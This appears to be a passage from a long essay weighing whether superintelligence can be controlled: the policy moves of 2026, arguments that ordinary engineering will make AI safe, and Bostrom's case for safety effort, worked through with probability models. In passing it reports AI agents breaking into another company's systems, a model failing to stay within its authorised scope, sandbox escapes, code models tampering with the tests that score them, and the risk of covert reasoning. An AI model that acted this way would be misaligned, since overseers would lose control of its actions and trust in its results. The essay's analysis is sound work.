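His 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*, had seemed to argue both sides, with a chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one called "Containment Must Be Possible". This is partly because he used "containment" more broadly, to mean a society's control over a whole technology. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, an interview about the book, he called the spread of advanced AI inevitable but thought people could still control it, because it runs on physical chips and cables. His model was aviation, which strict licensing has made very safe. So he doubted that the technology's spread could be stopped, but hoped to regulate how people used it. Many experts were less hopeful. Of the 213 in a survey Axios commissioned, only 19 per cent were confident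 that people would stay in control of AI.

Aviation investigators learned from each crash how to prevent the next. That precedent is encouraging for AI systems that fail in small ways, but less so for a system whose first serious failure might be too severe to recover from.

### Is superintelligence inevitable?

The usual objection to refusing to build superintelligence is that somebody will build it anyway. Early in his career, Bostrom wrote that people would probably create superior artificial minds even if there was no way to guarantee that those minds would never harm people. He later proposed a more general "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

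The conjecture may well be true, but it would be equally true whether superintelligence arrived in 2030 or 2300, and Yudkowsky says researchers need those 270 years. It also leaves open who will build the first superintelligence and how much they will know about controlling it.

In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* (2003), Bostrom replied to Rakesh Kapoor, a critic who thought human-level machine intelligence undesirable. He pointed out that AI might reduce other risks, so it was far from clear that it would increase total risk. Even if AI's risks did outweigh its benefits, he thought it "very far from obvious" that trying to slow its development would reduce those risks.

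Slowing down could backfire. If only the careful developers slowed down, careless ones would overtake them. If research stopped but chip factories kept running, whoever resumed it would have much more computing power and might advance very suddenly. These are good reasons to want a slowdown that covers everyone and limits chips as well as research, but weaker reasons to reject a slowdown altogether.

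Governments have restrained dangerous technology before, with mixed results. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and none has tested one in the atmosphere since. France and China did not join the treaty, but they stopped atmospheric tests in 1974 and 1980 respectively. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was much less effective. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Moscow did not admit this until 1992.

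Cheating on the test ban was easier to detect than cheating on the biological weapons convention. An atmospheric explosion scatters radioactive dust that other countries can detect, while a biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant, and the convention had no inspectors. Training the most capable AI models takes huge data centres that use as much electricity as a city, so for now it is harder to hide than a weapons laboratory. That will change if developers learn to train such models with far fewer chips. The test ban was also less restrictive than a ban on superintelligence would be, because it let the superpowers keep testing underground and building bombs.

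A country might expect much more from superintelligence than from another bomb test. Bourgon thinks that whoever controlled a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. But Yampolskiy argues that if nobody can control it, it doesn't matter who builds it, because it would be disastrous for everyone, including its makers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom he quotes, thought that even a proof that alignment was impossible would be useful, because it would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems.

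So the claims that advanced AI is inevitable and that nobody can contain it are less compatible than the attendee assumed. The more widely people believed that advanced AI could not be contained, the less reason they would have to build it. But they would all have to believe this. A government that thought it had even a modest chance of controlling a superintelligence might still race to build one, especially if it expected its rivals to do the same.

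### The argument in late 2026

In 2014 Bostrom saw no prospect of anyone stopping AI development. But in July 2026, employees of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and industry leaders including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

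On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of development. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports.

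On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. President Donald Trump was resisting calls for more oversight, even from the heads of AI companies. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the bill also calls for international agreements to prevent other countries from developing superintelligence, though the Trump administration has emphasised competing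 with them.

Regulators would also need to know when a system had become superintelligent. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have long been better than people at some tasks. Regulators would therefore have to decide how many tasks a system must do better than people to count as exceeding human cognitive ability.

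The idea that superintelligence is inevitable lost some support within the industry that autumn. In a post on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged other developers to rethink that idea, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But he also wrote in the post that "Superintelligence is arriving."

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Even if an AI were perfectly aligned, they argued, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." Their argument resembles Yampolskiy's objection to delegated control, but they would raise the limits as safety methods improved. OpenAI proposed to measure capability partly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text,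 as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains. OpenAI would combine this measure with other tests. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss how much more the same model can do when it has tools and time to use them.

Amodei published a second essay the same day. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that the company said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to help improve its successors. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let the government temporarily halt development that had become too dangerous. He called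 Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was scathing about the 14-day wait. He had already compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the driver's proposed speed from 50 to 85. He supposes that self-improvement might take six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, and probably less, since Anthropic could carry on with its older models in the meantime. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

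Casar responded to Amodei's essay by repeating, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when a new Congress meets. The Democrats' victories in November's midterm elections have made some safety law more likely, though not necessarily this one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. If he came to believe that they couldn't, he writes, Anthropic would stop. The first two arguments depend heavily on the third. An authoritarian state that built a superintelligence it could not control would not rule the world with it, and nobody could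 count on the benefits.

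## The case that ordinary engineering will make AI safe

Amodei's claim that people can build advanced AI safely has a long history. In September 1960, Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, went further, arguing in the journal Science that people need not fear a machine's will because a machine could not have one.

He was replying to Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published that May, Wiener (1960) had rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. One of his examples was an IBM draughts program that learned from past games how much weight to give different features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people could probably understand such machines eventually, but he warned that this might happen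 too late, as when a driver sees a wall but hits it before he can brake. He also thought that a machine could do harm by following its instructions. An owner who programmed a bottle factory for maximum output might go bankrupt, surrounded by bottles he couldn't sell, before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

Arthur Samuel, who had programmed the draughts player, was unimpressed. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in." He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that followed from these by rules the programmer had specified.

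This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to rebel out of spite, but it doesn't answer the example of the bottle factory, which does exactly what its owner told it to do. Subsidiary intentions also make Bostrom's paperclip maker dangerous. Samuel put a method of learning into his draughts program, but he did not choose the weights it learned, and the program beat him using them.

Two decades later, Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and said that computers had contributed a great deal to progress. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* makes a similar point about today's warnings, noting that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. But the machines of those decades were weak. Samuel wrote that Wiener had been calmer in 1952 because Wiener then thought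 computers would always be far simpler than brains, and that the gap had since narrowed a great deal.

### Safety as part of the job

The psychologist Steven Pinker allows that machines can have goals, but he doesn't expect them to want power. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he argues that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Humans want to dominate their rivals because of natural selection, and a machine that did not evolve that way need not share the desire. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, likes to cite orangutans, which he describes as clever but with no wish to dominate anyone.

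Bostrom could accept all of this, because his paperclip maker wants power only as a way to make paperclips. Pinker thinks such stories are self-refuting. They require engineers brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and an AI that could rewire human brains but would misunderstand a simple request. The ability to balance conflicting goals, he writes, "is not an add-on to intelligence that engineers might forget to install." He considers it part of intelligence, along with the ability to work out what a speaker means, so an AI clever enough to manage a dam should know that its owners don't want it to flood the town.

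An advanced AI probably would know what people want, but it might not care, just as a swindler can understand his victims well. Pinker himself distinguishes being smart from wanting something. If he is right, an AI smart enough to understand what people want won't necessarily want it too.

His historical argument is stronger. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Pinker expects AI to become safer in the same way, because developers build it step by step, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it. He credits the fall in deaths to governments and engineers who studied accident statistics and introduced many regulations, devices and design changes to make things safer.

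LeCun's favourite comparison for AI is the jet engine. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his time as Meta's chief AI scientist, he says that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it and hoped it wouldn't blow up. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died along the way. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him comparing worry about superhuman AI today to worry about turbojet safety in 1920, before turbojets existed.

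LeCun proposes that developers hard-wire certain objectives into an AI so that it cannot produce output that breaks its guardrails. He told TIME that choosing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people. That is only moderately reassuring, because clever people find loopholes in laws and legislators have to keep closing them. Today's chatbots also lack this design. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he agrees with many safety researchers that models of the current type are uncontrollable, but he is calm about them because he thinks they are too weak to be a threat.

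LeCun's timetable is also a problem for the comparison with jets. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he thinks human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, though probably through a new kind of system, whereas aircraft engineers had decades. He still expects people to stay in charge. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares future scientists and their AI systems to professors with doctoral students, some of them cleverer than their supervisors, but notes that doctoral students, unlike the AI systems, are supposed to become independent.

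Engineers can learn from failures only if they survive them, and Ben Garfinkel, who in 2020 was a researcher at Bostrom's own institute, gives a reason to think that they would. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he suggests that AI systems may take over human tasks gradually, over many years. People will probably see mild versions of any serious faults first, in systems too limited to destroy the world.

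Garfinkel also questions the argument that advanced AI will probably be dangerous because most of the goals it could have would be dangerous. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but nobody expects to board a plane like that, because engineers don't choose designs at random.

Garfinkel doesn't treat gradual progress as a complete answer. People have watched climate change coming for decades without dealing with it adequately. Early failures also give warning only of later failures that resemble them, and Bostrom's smile-seeking AI would give none. Garfinkel provides one of the best arguments for the view that safety will come automatically, but he doesn't hold that view himself, and Lempel and colleagues say that he supports the continued growth of AI safety as a field.

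### Agar's batteries and Tyrannosaurus

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) uses similar ideas to argue against any delay. He accepts that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that, if one set out to exterminate humanity, people could probably do little about it. But he thinks Bostrom confuses this conditional claim with a much stronger one, that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence with that goal. Bostrom's thought experiments, in which he plays the AI and defeats one safeguard after another, support only the conditional claim. According to Agar, the stronger claim is the one that would justify a delay.

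He then divides unsolved technical problems into those that people can rationally expect to solve and those that they can't. Better batteries for electric cars are an example of the first kind. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Even if nobody yet knew how to reach 600, engineers would know roughly where the solution would come from, because they would mostly have to continue what they were already doing. A city planner could sensibly choose sites for charging stations assuming that the engineers would succeed.

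By contrast, time travel may not violate any law of physics, but no existing technology is leading towards it, so it would be odd to start building cages for a live Tyrannosaurus fetched from the Cretaceous. Agar stresses that a rational expectation is not a guarantee. An unknown physical law might limit batteries, for example, but he thinks this unlikely.

He puts the control of AI in the same class as batteries because of how he expects machines to acquire agency, the ability to make plans and carry them out in the world. Computers can beat anyone at chess, but making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is very hard for a robot. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could identify Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a visit there. Someone switched Watson off after the match, while its opponents went on to do other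 things.

If agency develops slowly, the first AIs to act on their own will be clumsy, and people will have many chances to correct them. Agar imagines an AI that studies the causes of cancer and forms the goal of giving people cancer. To succeed, it would have to know how people would react when it suddenly started recommending tobacco and sunbeds. A clumsy AI would not know this, so its makers would notice and reprogram it. He thinks this would be easier than reforming a teenager, because parents cannot reprogram their children. As the AIs became more capable, their makers would keep teaching them morality, and the many well-behaved AIs would restrain any that turned out badly.

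If the solution will come from progress in AI, delaying progress delays the solution. It also delays benefits such as better cancer treatment. Agar compares the remaining risk to that of a morning jog, which briefly raises the chance of a heart attack but is still worth it for most healthy people.

A jogger, however, risks only her own life. Agar calls a hostile superintelligence very improbable, but he gives no estimate, and he grants that people probably could not stop one. People can want a delay without thinking this outcome is likely, and many would think even a 3 per cent chance of it worth a delay.

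The battery comparison has a weakness too, because an AI's goals are much harder to test than a battery's range, which anyone can measure by driving until the car stops. As a result, AI engineers can't easily tell whether they are making progress.

Events have partly supported Agar. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the victim detected the attack within days, which fits his prediction that people would notice early misbehaviour. But he expected programmers to fix such faults by rewriting the code responsible, whereas the makers of a modern model have to retrain it and then check whether the retraining worked. Software agents can also do damage even if they are bad at everyday tasks such as making coffee.

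Finally, his case against delay assumes that the work that makes AI more capable also makes it controllable. If the two kinds of work are partly separate, developers can slow work on capability while continuing work on control, as Amodei wants.

### Three beliefs under one label

Bostrom's description of the automatic camp covers at least three beliefs. Samuel believed there was no problem, because a machine has no will. Pinker's view of intelligence suggests that companies will solve the problem in the course of making AI useful, since a system that misunderstood its users would be a bad product. LeCun's example of jets and Agar's example of batteries suggest that people will solve it by working on it when the time comes.

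If engineers are going to solve the problem later, someone has to make a special effort, which wouldn't be necessary if there were no problem or if useful products turned out safe anyway. The dispute is then over when to start. Neither LeCun nor Agar thinks the problem will solve itself. LeCun told TIME that AI safety was "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve," and Agar writes that the benefits of AI don't excuse anyone from taking reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

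Bostrom's complaint about the current lack of effort does apply to people who would wait. Whether they are wrong to wait depends on how hard the problem is and how much warning there will be.

Some people who dismiss the fear of superintelligence still want safety work today. An essay in Persuasion calls it preposterous that AIs will develop their own goals and decide to exterminate people, but also says that building independent expertise to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems should be a priority.

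### Does safety come free?

The belief that safety will be a by-product is now often called "alignment by default". Its supporters expect the ordinary training that makes a model useful to give it acceptable aims as well. One of their better arguments is that people can train a model to behave well without defining good behaviour precisely. Garfinkel points out that engineers have trained systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody could write down exact rules for either.

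Chatbots seem to support the view that ordinary engineering will make AI safe. LeCun and Manyika discuss a standard training method in which a model produces many answers, people rate them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the kind that people rated highly. The same ratings can make a chatbot more helpful and less offensive, and companies have a commercial reason to want both. But companies that use this method today are benefiting from earlier safety research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, published an influential version in 2017, and making AI safer was one of their aims.

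A better example of a free gain is that people can often read a model's reasoning. Developers had models work through problems in words mainly because it improved their answers. The essay in Persuasion argues that this has made AI more transparent than older software, because users can see how a chatbot interprets their instructions. However, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a widespread view among safety researchers that alignment will become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. If that happens, developers will have to work to keep models' reasoning readable.

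Good behaviour in training also has to carry over to new situations. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, said in an interview in June 2026 that he and Amodei had disagreed about this since around 2018. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on good behaviour and then made it larger, the good behaviour would generalise. Irving was less confident. He described a DeepMind model called Sparrow, which had learned to answer factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems.

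The team could fix a fault like that once they saw it, and AI systems may increasingly help with such repairs. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research) mitigated ten target failures. This is encouraging for Agar's view that progress in AI will supply the solution. But the study was a safety project, and people had to decide that these failures were worth fixing and assign the systems to them. Developers also can't set automated researchers to fix a failure that nobody has noticed or imagined.

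The following month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Reuters report that cited The Wall Street Journal. This is roughly how Pinker and LeCun expect engineers to behave: they test a product, find a fault and hold the product back. But it counts against alignment by default, because a leading AI company had trained a model for release that still lacked a basic kind of reliability. The public was safer because OpenAI had looked for the fault and then given up a product launch.

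Holding back a model's release doesn't protect anyone from what it does inside the company. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often run models internally without safeguards. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. Nuclear plants are a good precedent for LeCun's belief that engineers can manage dangerous technology, but their operators have to work on safety separately from generating electricity.

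LeCun has no concerns about human extinction, Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun attributes the year's incidents with rogue agents to leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test AI. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden, also blames the companies rather than any will in the software. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she calls such incidents a foreseeable result of "underinvestment in containment and testing."

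If they are right, engineers know how to fix this kind of fault. But the companies had plenty of money, skilled staff and strong reasons to avoid embarrassment, and they still did not build adequate sandboxes. LeCun's diagnosis is therefore much stronger evidence that engineers can make AI safe than that they will do so without special effort.

Irving thinks the companies' plans might work even for superintelligence. The companies intend to train models to have good character, use capable AIs to supervise other AIs, and watch closely for deception. All of this takes deliberate effort, and he knows of no strong argument that it will be enough. The evidence so far comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways, and people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct it if it isn't. Once models surpass their supervisors, they will increasingly provide the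 feedback that trains their successors. Without evidence from that stage, confidence in the plans is premature, though they may still work.

Irving also warns that training models to plan better can strengthen their tendency to gather resources and keep their options open, even if nobody gives them a desire for power.

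## Bostrom's reply: why effort matters and neglect is a choice

Nobody knows yet whether the companies' plans for superintelligence will work, or how much their chances would improve with more safety work. At the Royal Society, Bostrom criticized people who thought they already knew. Both the hopeless camp, which expects people to fail regardless, and the automatic camp, which expects them to succeed regardless, think extra work would change nothing.

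### What a little more effort is worth

Let P(x) be the chance that advanced AI turns out well if people put x units of effort into safety, and let V be how much better a good outcome is than a bad one. If one more unit raises the chance by P′(x), the slope of P at x, then that unit is worth

V × P′(x).

Both camps think P is flat, one near 0 and the other near 1. If P is flat, extra effort doesn't change it, so that effort is worth nothing, however large V is.

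But someone unsure how hard the problem is should average the slope over every difficulty she thinks possible. If some of those slopes are positive and none is negative, the average is positive. So she can think the problem is probably hopeless and still have a reason to work on it.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, suggested in 2014 how to take this average for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even roughly. People could estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop fairly well, hard as that would be, but not the cost of building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumes that people solve a problem completely once they have spent a threshold amount of resources, D, on it, and not at all before that. His rough test of ignorance is that, for any number X, people should be no more than 30 per cent confident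 that D lies between X and 10X.

The simplest model treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, so D is as likely to fall between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. If D lies between a and b, the chance of success after effort z is ln(z/a) / ln(b/a), where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of effort in that range adds the same amount to the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt calls the approximation crude. He also notes that some problems will turn out to be impossible, so a model of AI safety should allow for that and for the possibility that safety needs no special effort.

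For example, suppose someone gives the hopeless view a 30 per cent chance and the automatic view another 30, and spreads the remaining 40 per cent over difficulties from 1 to 10,000 units. In that range,

P(x) = 0.3 + 0.4 × ln x / ln 10,000.

With 1,000 units of effort, the chance of a good outcome is 60 per cent. Doubling the effort to 2,000 units adds 0.4 × ln 2 / ln 10,000, or about 3 percentage points.

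Someone much closer to the attendee's position might give the hopeless view 90 per cent and the automatic view 5 per cent. That leaves 5 per cent for the cases in which effort decides the outcome, so the same doubling adds about 0.4 of a percentage point, an eighth as much. If the bad outcome is the death of everyone alive, that is still equivalent on average to saving about 30 million people.

Multiplying a probability by V can justify almost anything if V is big enough and nobody checks the probability, and these probabilities are invented. But someone who dismisses the work entirely is also guessing at the probabilities, and with much more confidence.

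The example also shows why early work can be so productive. Going from 10 units to 20 adds the same 3 points as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes a hundredth of the extra effort. Effective altruists often split the value of extra work into three factors, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a post on their forum, explains. Importance is the good that comes from solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share solved by a given percentage increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more unit increases the total, so it shrinks as the total grows. In the first example, a 1 per cent increase in effort adds about 0.04 of a percentage point at any level from 1 to 10,000 units, so extra units lose value only because the problem becomes less neglected.

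A long record of failure can strengthen the case for carrying on. Suppose that 1,000 units of work and all the ordinary engineering of the time have produced no solution, and that people would have recognised one. In the first example, this rules out the automatic view and three-quarters of the 40 per cent in between. The chance that the problem is hopeless rises from 30 to 75 per cent, but the chance that the next 1,000 units will solve it also rises, from 3 to 7.5 per cent, because the failures have ruled out the cases in which that work would have been unnecessary. This reasoning is less helpful for AI safety than for most problems, since people may not recognise a solution until they have built the AI that needs it.

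The value of one more unit of effort can also be a poor guide to the value of a large increase. If a solution needs at least 5,000 units and people have put in 1,000, another 1,000 will achieve nothing, but another 9,000 might solve the problem. A researcher could then be right that her work won't matter unless many others join her, but a government would be wrong to refuse all research funding for that reason, because it could pay for the others.

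### Three scenarios from an AI company

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the range of difficulty in much the same way. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are already largely sufficient. In its intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is possible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In its pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, or dictate the system's values, so nobody should build one. Anthropic expects safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenarios, which Bostrom's argument also implies.

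Unlike Bostrom's two camps, Anthropic sees useful work in the other scenarios too. If alignment is easy, people still have to deal with misuse, automation and shifts in international power. If it is impossible, people have to collect the evidence and persuade governments to prevent dangerous AI from being developed. So even if more technical work on alignment wouldn't change P, other kinds of effort could.

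Anthropic also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. It concludes that developers should assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they aren't. A company that builds such systems has an interest in deciding that its evidence is sufficient, so it would be better if someone else made that judgment.

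### The idle argument

Cicero complained about reasoning that makes effort seem pointless long before Bostrom did. In *On Fate*, which he wrote in 44 BC, he describes the "idle argument". According to this argument, fate has already decided whether you will recover from an illness, and calling a doctor won't change the outcome, so there is no point in calling one. Anyone who lived by this argument would never do anything.

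The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed that fate governs everything, replied that some events are fated together. Cicero gives the example of Laius, the father of Oedipus, who could not have been fated to have a son whether or not he slept with a woman. Similarly, you may be fated to recover because you call a doctor. So the future can be fixed and still depend on what people do.

This is a good reply to anyone who believes AI will turn out well and infers from that alone that it will do so whatever people do. It also applies to the attendee's remark about the AI "that will happen". If advanced AI arrives, it will be because people built it. Even if someone correctly predicts that people will build it, it doesn't follow that it would exist if they all stopped.

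But neither camp has to make this mistake. The idle argument gives no reason to think that doctors are useless, and it applies equally to a broken leg and the plague. The hopeless camp does give a reason to think safety work is useless, because it holds that less intelligent things can't control much more intelligent ones. This is like saying that the disease is incurable. If that is true, Chrysippus's reply doesn't help, because no visit from a doctor leads to a recovery. The automatic camp thinks AI will turn out safe without special effort, much as a patient recovers from a cold without a doctor.

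Bostrom's reply depends on the cases between certain safety and certain disaster, where safety work could change the outcome. He has to argue from evidence about AI that these cases are likely enough to matter, because the two camps could reach the same conclusion without either being wrong. Similarly, a patient who knew she had either a cold or an incurable disease would be right not to call a doctor for a cure, and should call one only if she might have something treatable.

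### Effort against building, and effort that backfires

Even if nobody can control a superintelligence, people can try not to build one. Yampolskiy believes control is impossible and would rather they didn't, though preventing it would take a great deal of effort. The two imaginary people from the worked example can compare that effort with safety research, assuming that someone will almost certainly build a superintelligence and that it counts as a good outcome if nobody does.

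| | 30% hopeless, 30% automatic | 90% hopeless, 5% automatic |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a good outcome at 1,000 units** | 60% | 9% |
| **Gain from doubling safety work** | 3 points | 0.4 points |
| **Gain if the chance that nobody builds it rises by 1 point** | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |

For the pessimist, raising the chance that nobody builds the AI by one percentage point does more than twice as much good as doubling the research. For the other person, a campaign against building would have to raise that chance by about 7.5 points to match doubling the research. This comparison leaves out the benefits people would lose by not building the AI and the cost of either kind of effort. But it shows how pessimism about control can be a reason to work on something else. Bostrom's description was unfair to pessimists like Yampolskiy, though it may have been fair to the attendee, who took it for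 granted that AI was coming.

Some safety work may make a good outcome less likely, so that P slopes downwards. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger from artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would give its users. It might help people find what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap technologies that could kill most of humanity, such as an engineered virus. An AI that obeyed a doomsday cult would be as dangerous as one that obeyed nobody.

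Nielsen thinks work on alignment brings this power closer because it makes AI a better product. His main example is training models on people's ratings, which made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots. This contributed to its success and helped start a very expensive race. Alignment also does little to stop people who don't want their models aligned. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful in making pandemic agents.

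Nielsen compares alignment researchers to a swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms would help her up to a point, but if she cared only about her arms, she would end up a weightlifter. Similarly, people who concentrate on controlling an AI may come to think that control makes them safe. He thinks many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he very much hopes he is wrong.

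*Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, another post on the effective altruists' forum, raises a related worry. Company leaders and governments probably won't release an AI while they can see a serious problem with it. If researchers solve the problems that leaders can see, leaders lose their reason to wait and release the AI sooner, with the problems they can't see still unsolved. On this argument, work on obvious problems may do more harm than good.

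The harm such work does depends on how long people would otherwise have waited and what they would have done with the time. In the first worked example, an extra 1,000 units of safety work gains nothing if it makes AI arrive so much sooner that other people do 1,000 fewer units. That seems possible for work that mainly makes chatbots more pleasant to use, but less likely for work that exposes dangerous faults, because a company that learns of one has a reason to delay.

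Nielsen doesn't want people to stop working on safety either. He suggests they ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or helps the rest of society govern AI and defend itself, and he thinks the second is nearly always better. He admits he can't see a complete path to success. His objection is a good reason to distinguish between kinds of effort, since P may rise with one and fall with another, but it doesn't imply that effort makes no difference.

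### Whether the work came too early

In 2015, many AI researchers thought it was too early to worry about advanced AI, or that there would never be a need to. According to Khatchadourian, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher said he didn't worry about it for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. At the time, AI could barely guide a robot to open a door.

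Someone can take the danger seriously and still think it is too early to work on it. If Alan Turing had tried to solve computer hacking in 1945, for example, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box.

The blogger Scott Alexander discussed that comparison in 2015 and answered that some problems affect so many kinds of minds that people can study them before they know what an advanced AI will look like. One of his examples is a system that learns from rewards. People with electrodes in certain parts of their brains have pressed the stimulation button thousands of times an hour and neglected everything else. Similarly, an AI that earns a reward for each cancer it cures might find it easier to change the number that records its cures than to cure more cancers.

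Alexander also gave two reasons not to leave the work to later researchers, even though they would know more about AI. Their tests on weaker AIs could mislead them, as with Bostrom's smile-seeking AI. And if AI went from human-level to far beyond it within months, they would have no time to start from scratch. He gave only about even odds to each of two claims: that useful research was already possible, and that it would be unwise to wait.

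He was right about the example. AI models that learn to write code do sometimes tamper with the tests that score them. But the people who foresaw this had only identified the problem, and engineers are still trying to solve it.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) offered a more formal argument for starting early. He compared safety work for a world in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world in which it arrives in the 50 years after that. If it arrives late, many more people will have time to work on the problem, so each unit of work today will matter less. He asked researchers at his institute for estimates. Their median answers were that early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and the late case would eventually receive ten times the resources. The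 product of these figures is 3.3, so by these estimates work on the early case was worth about three times as much, despite being less likely to be needed.

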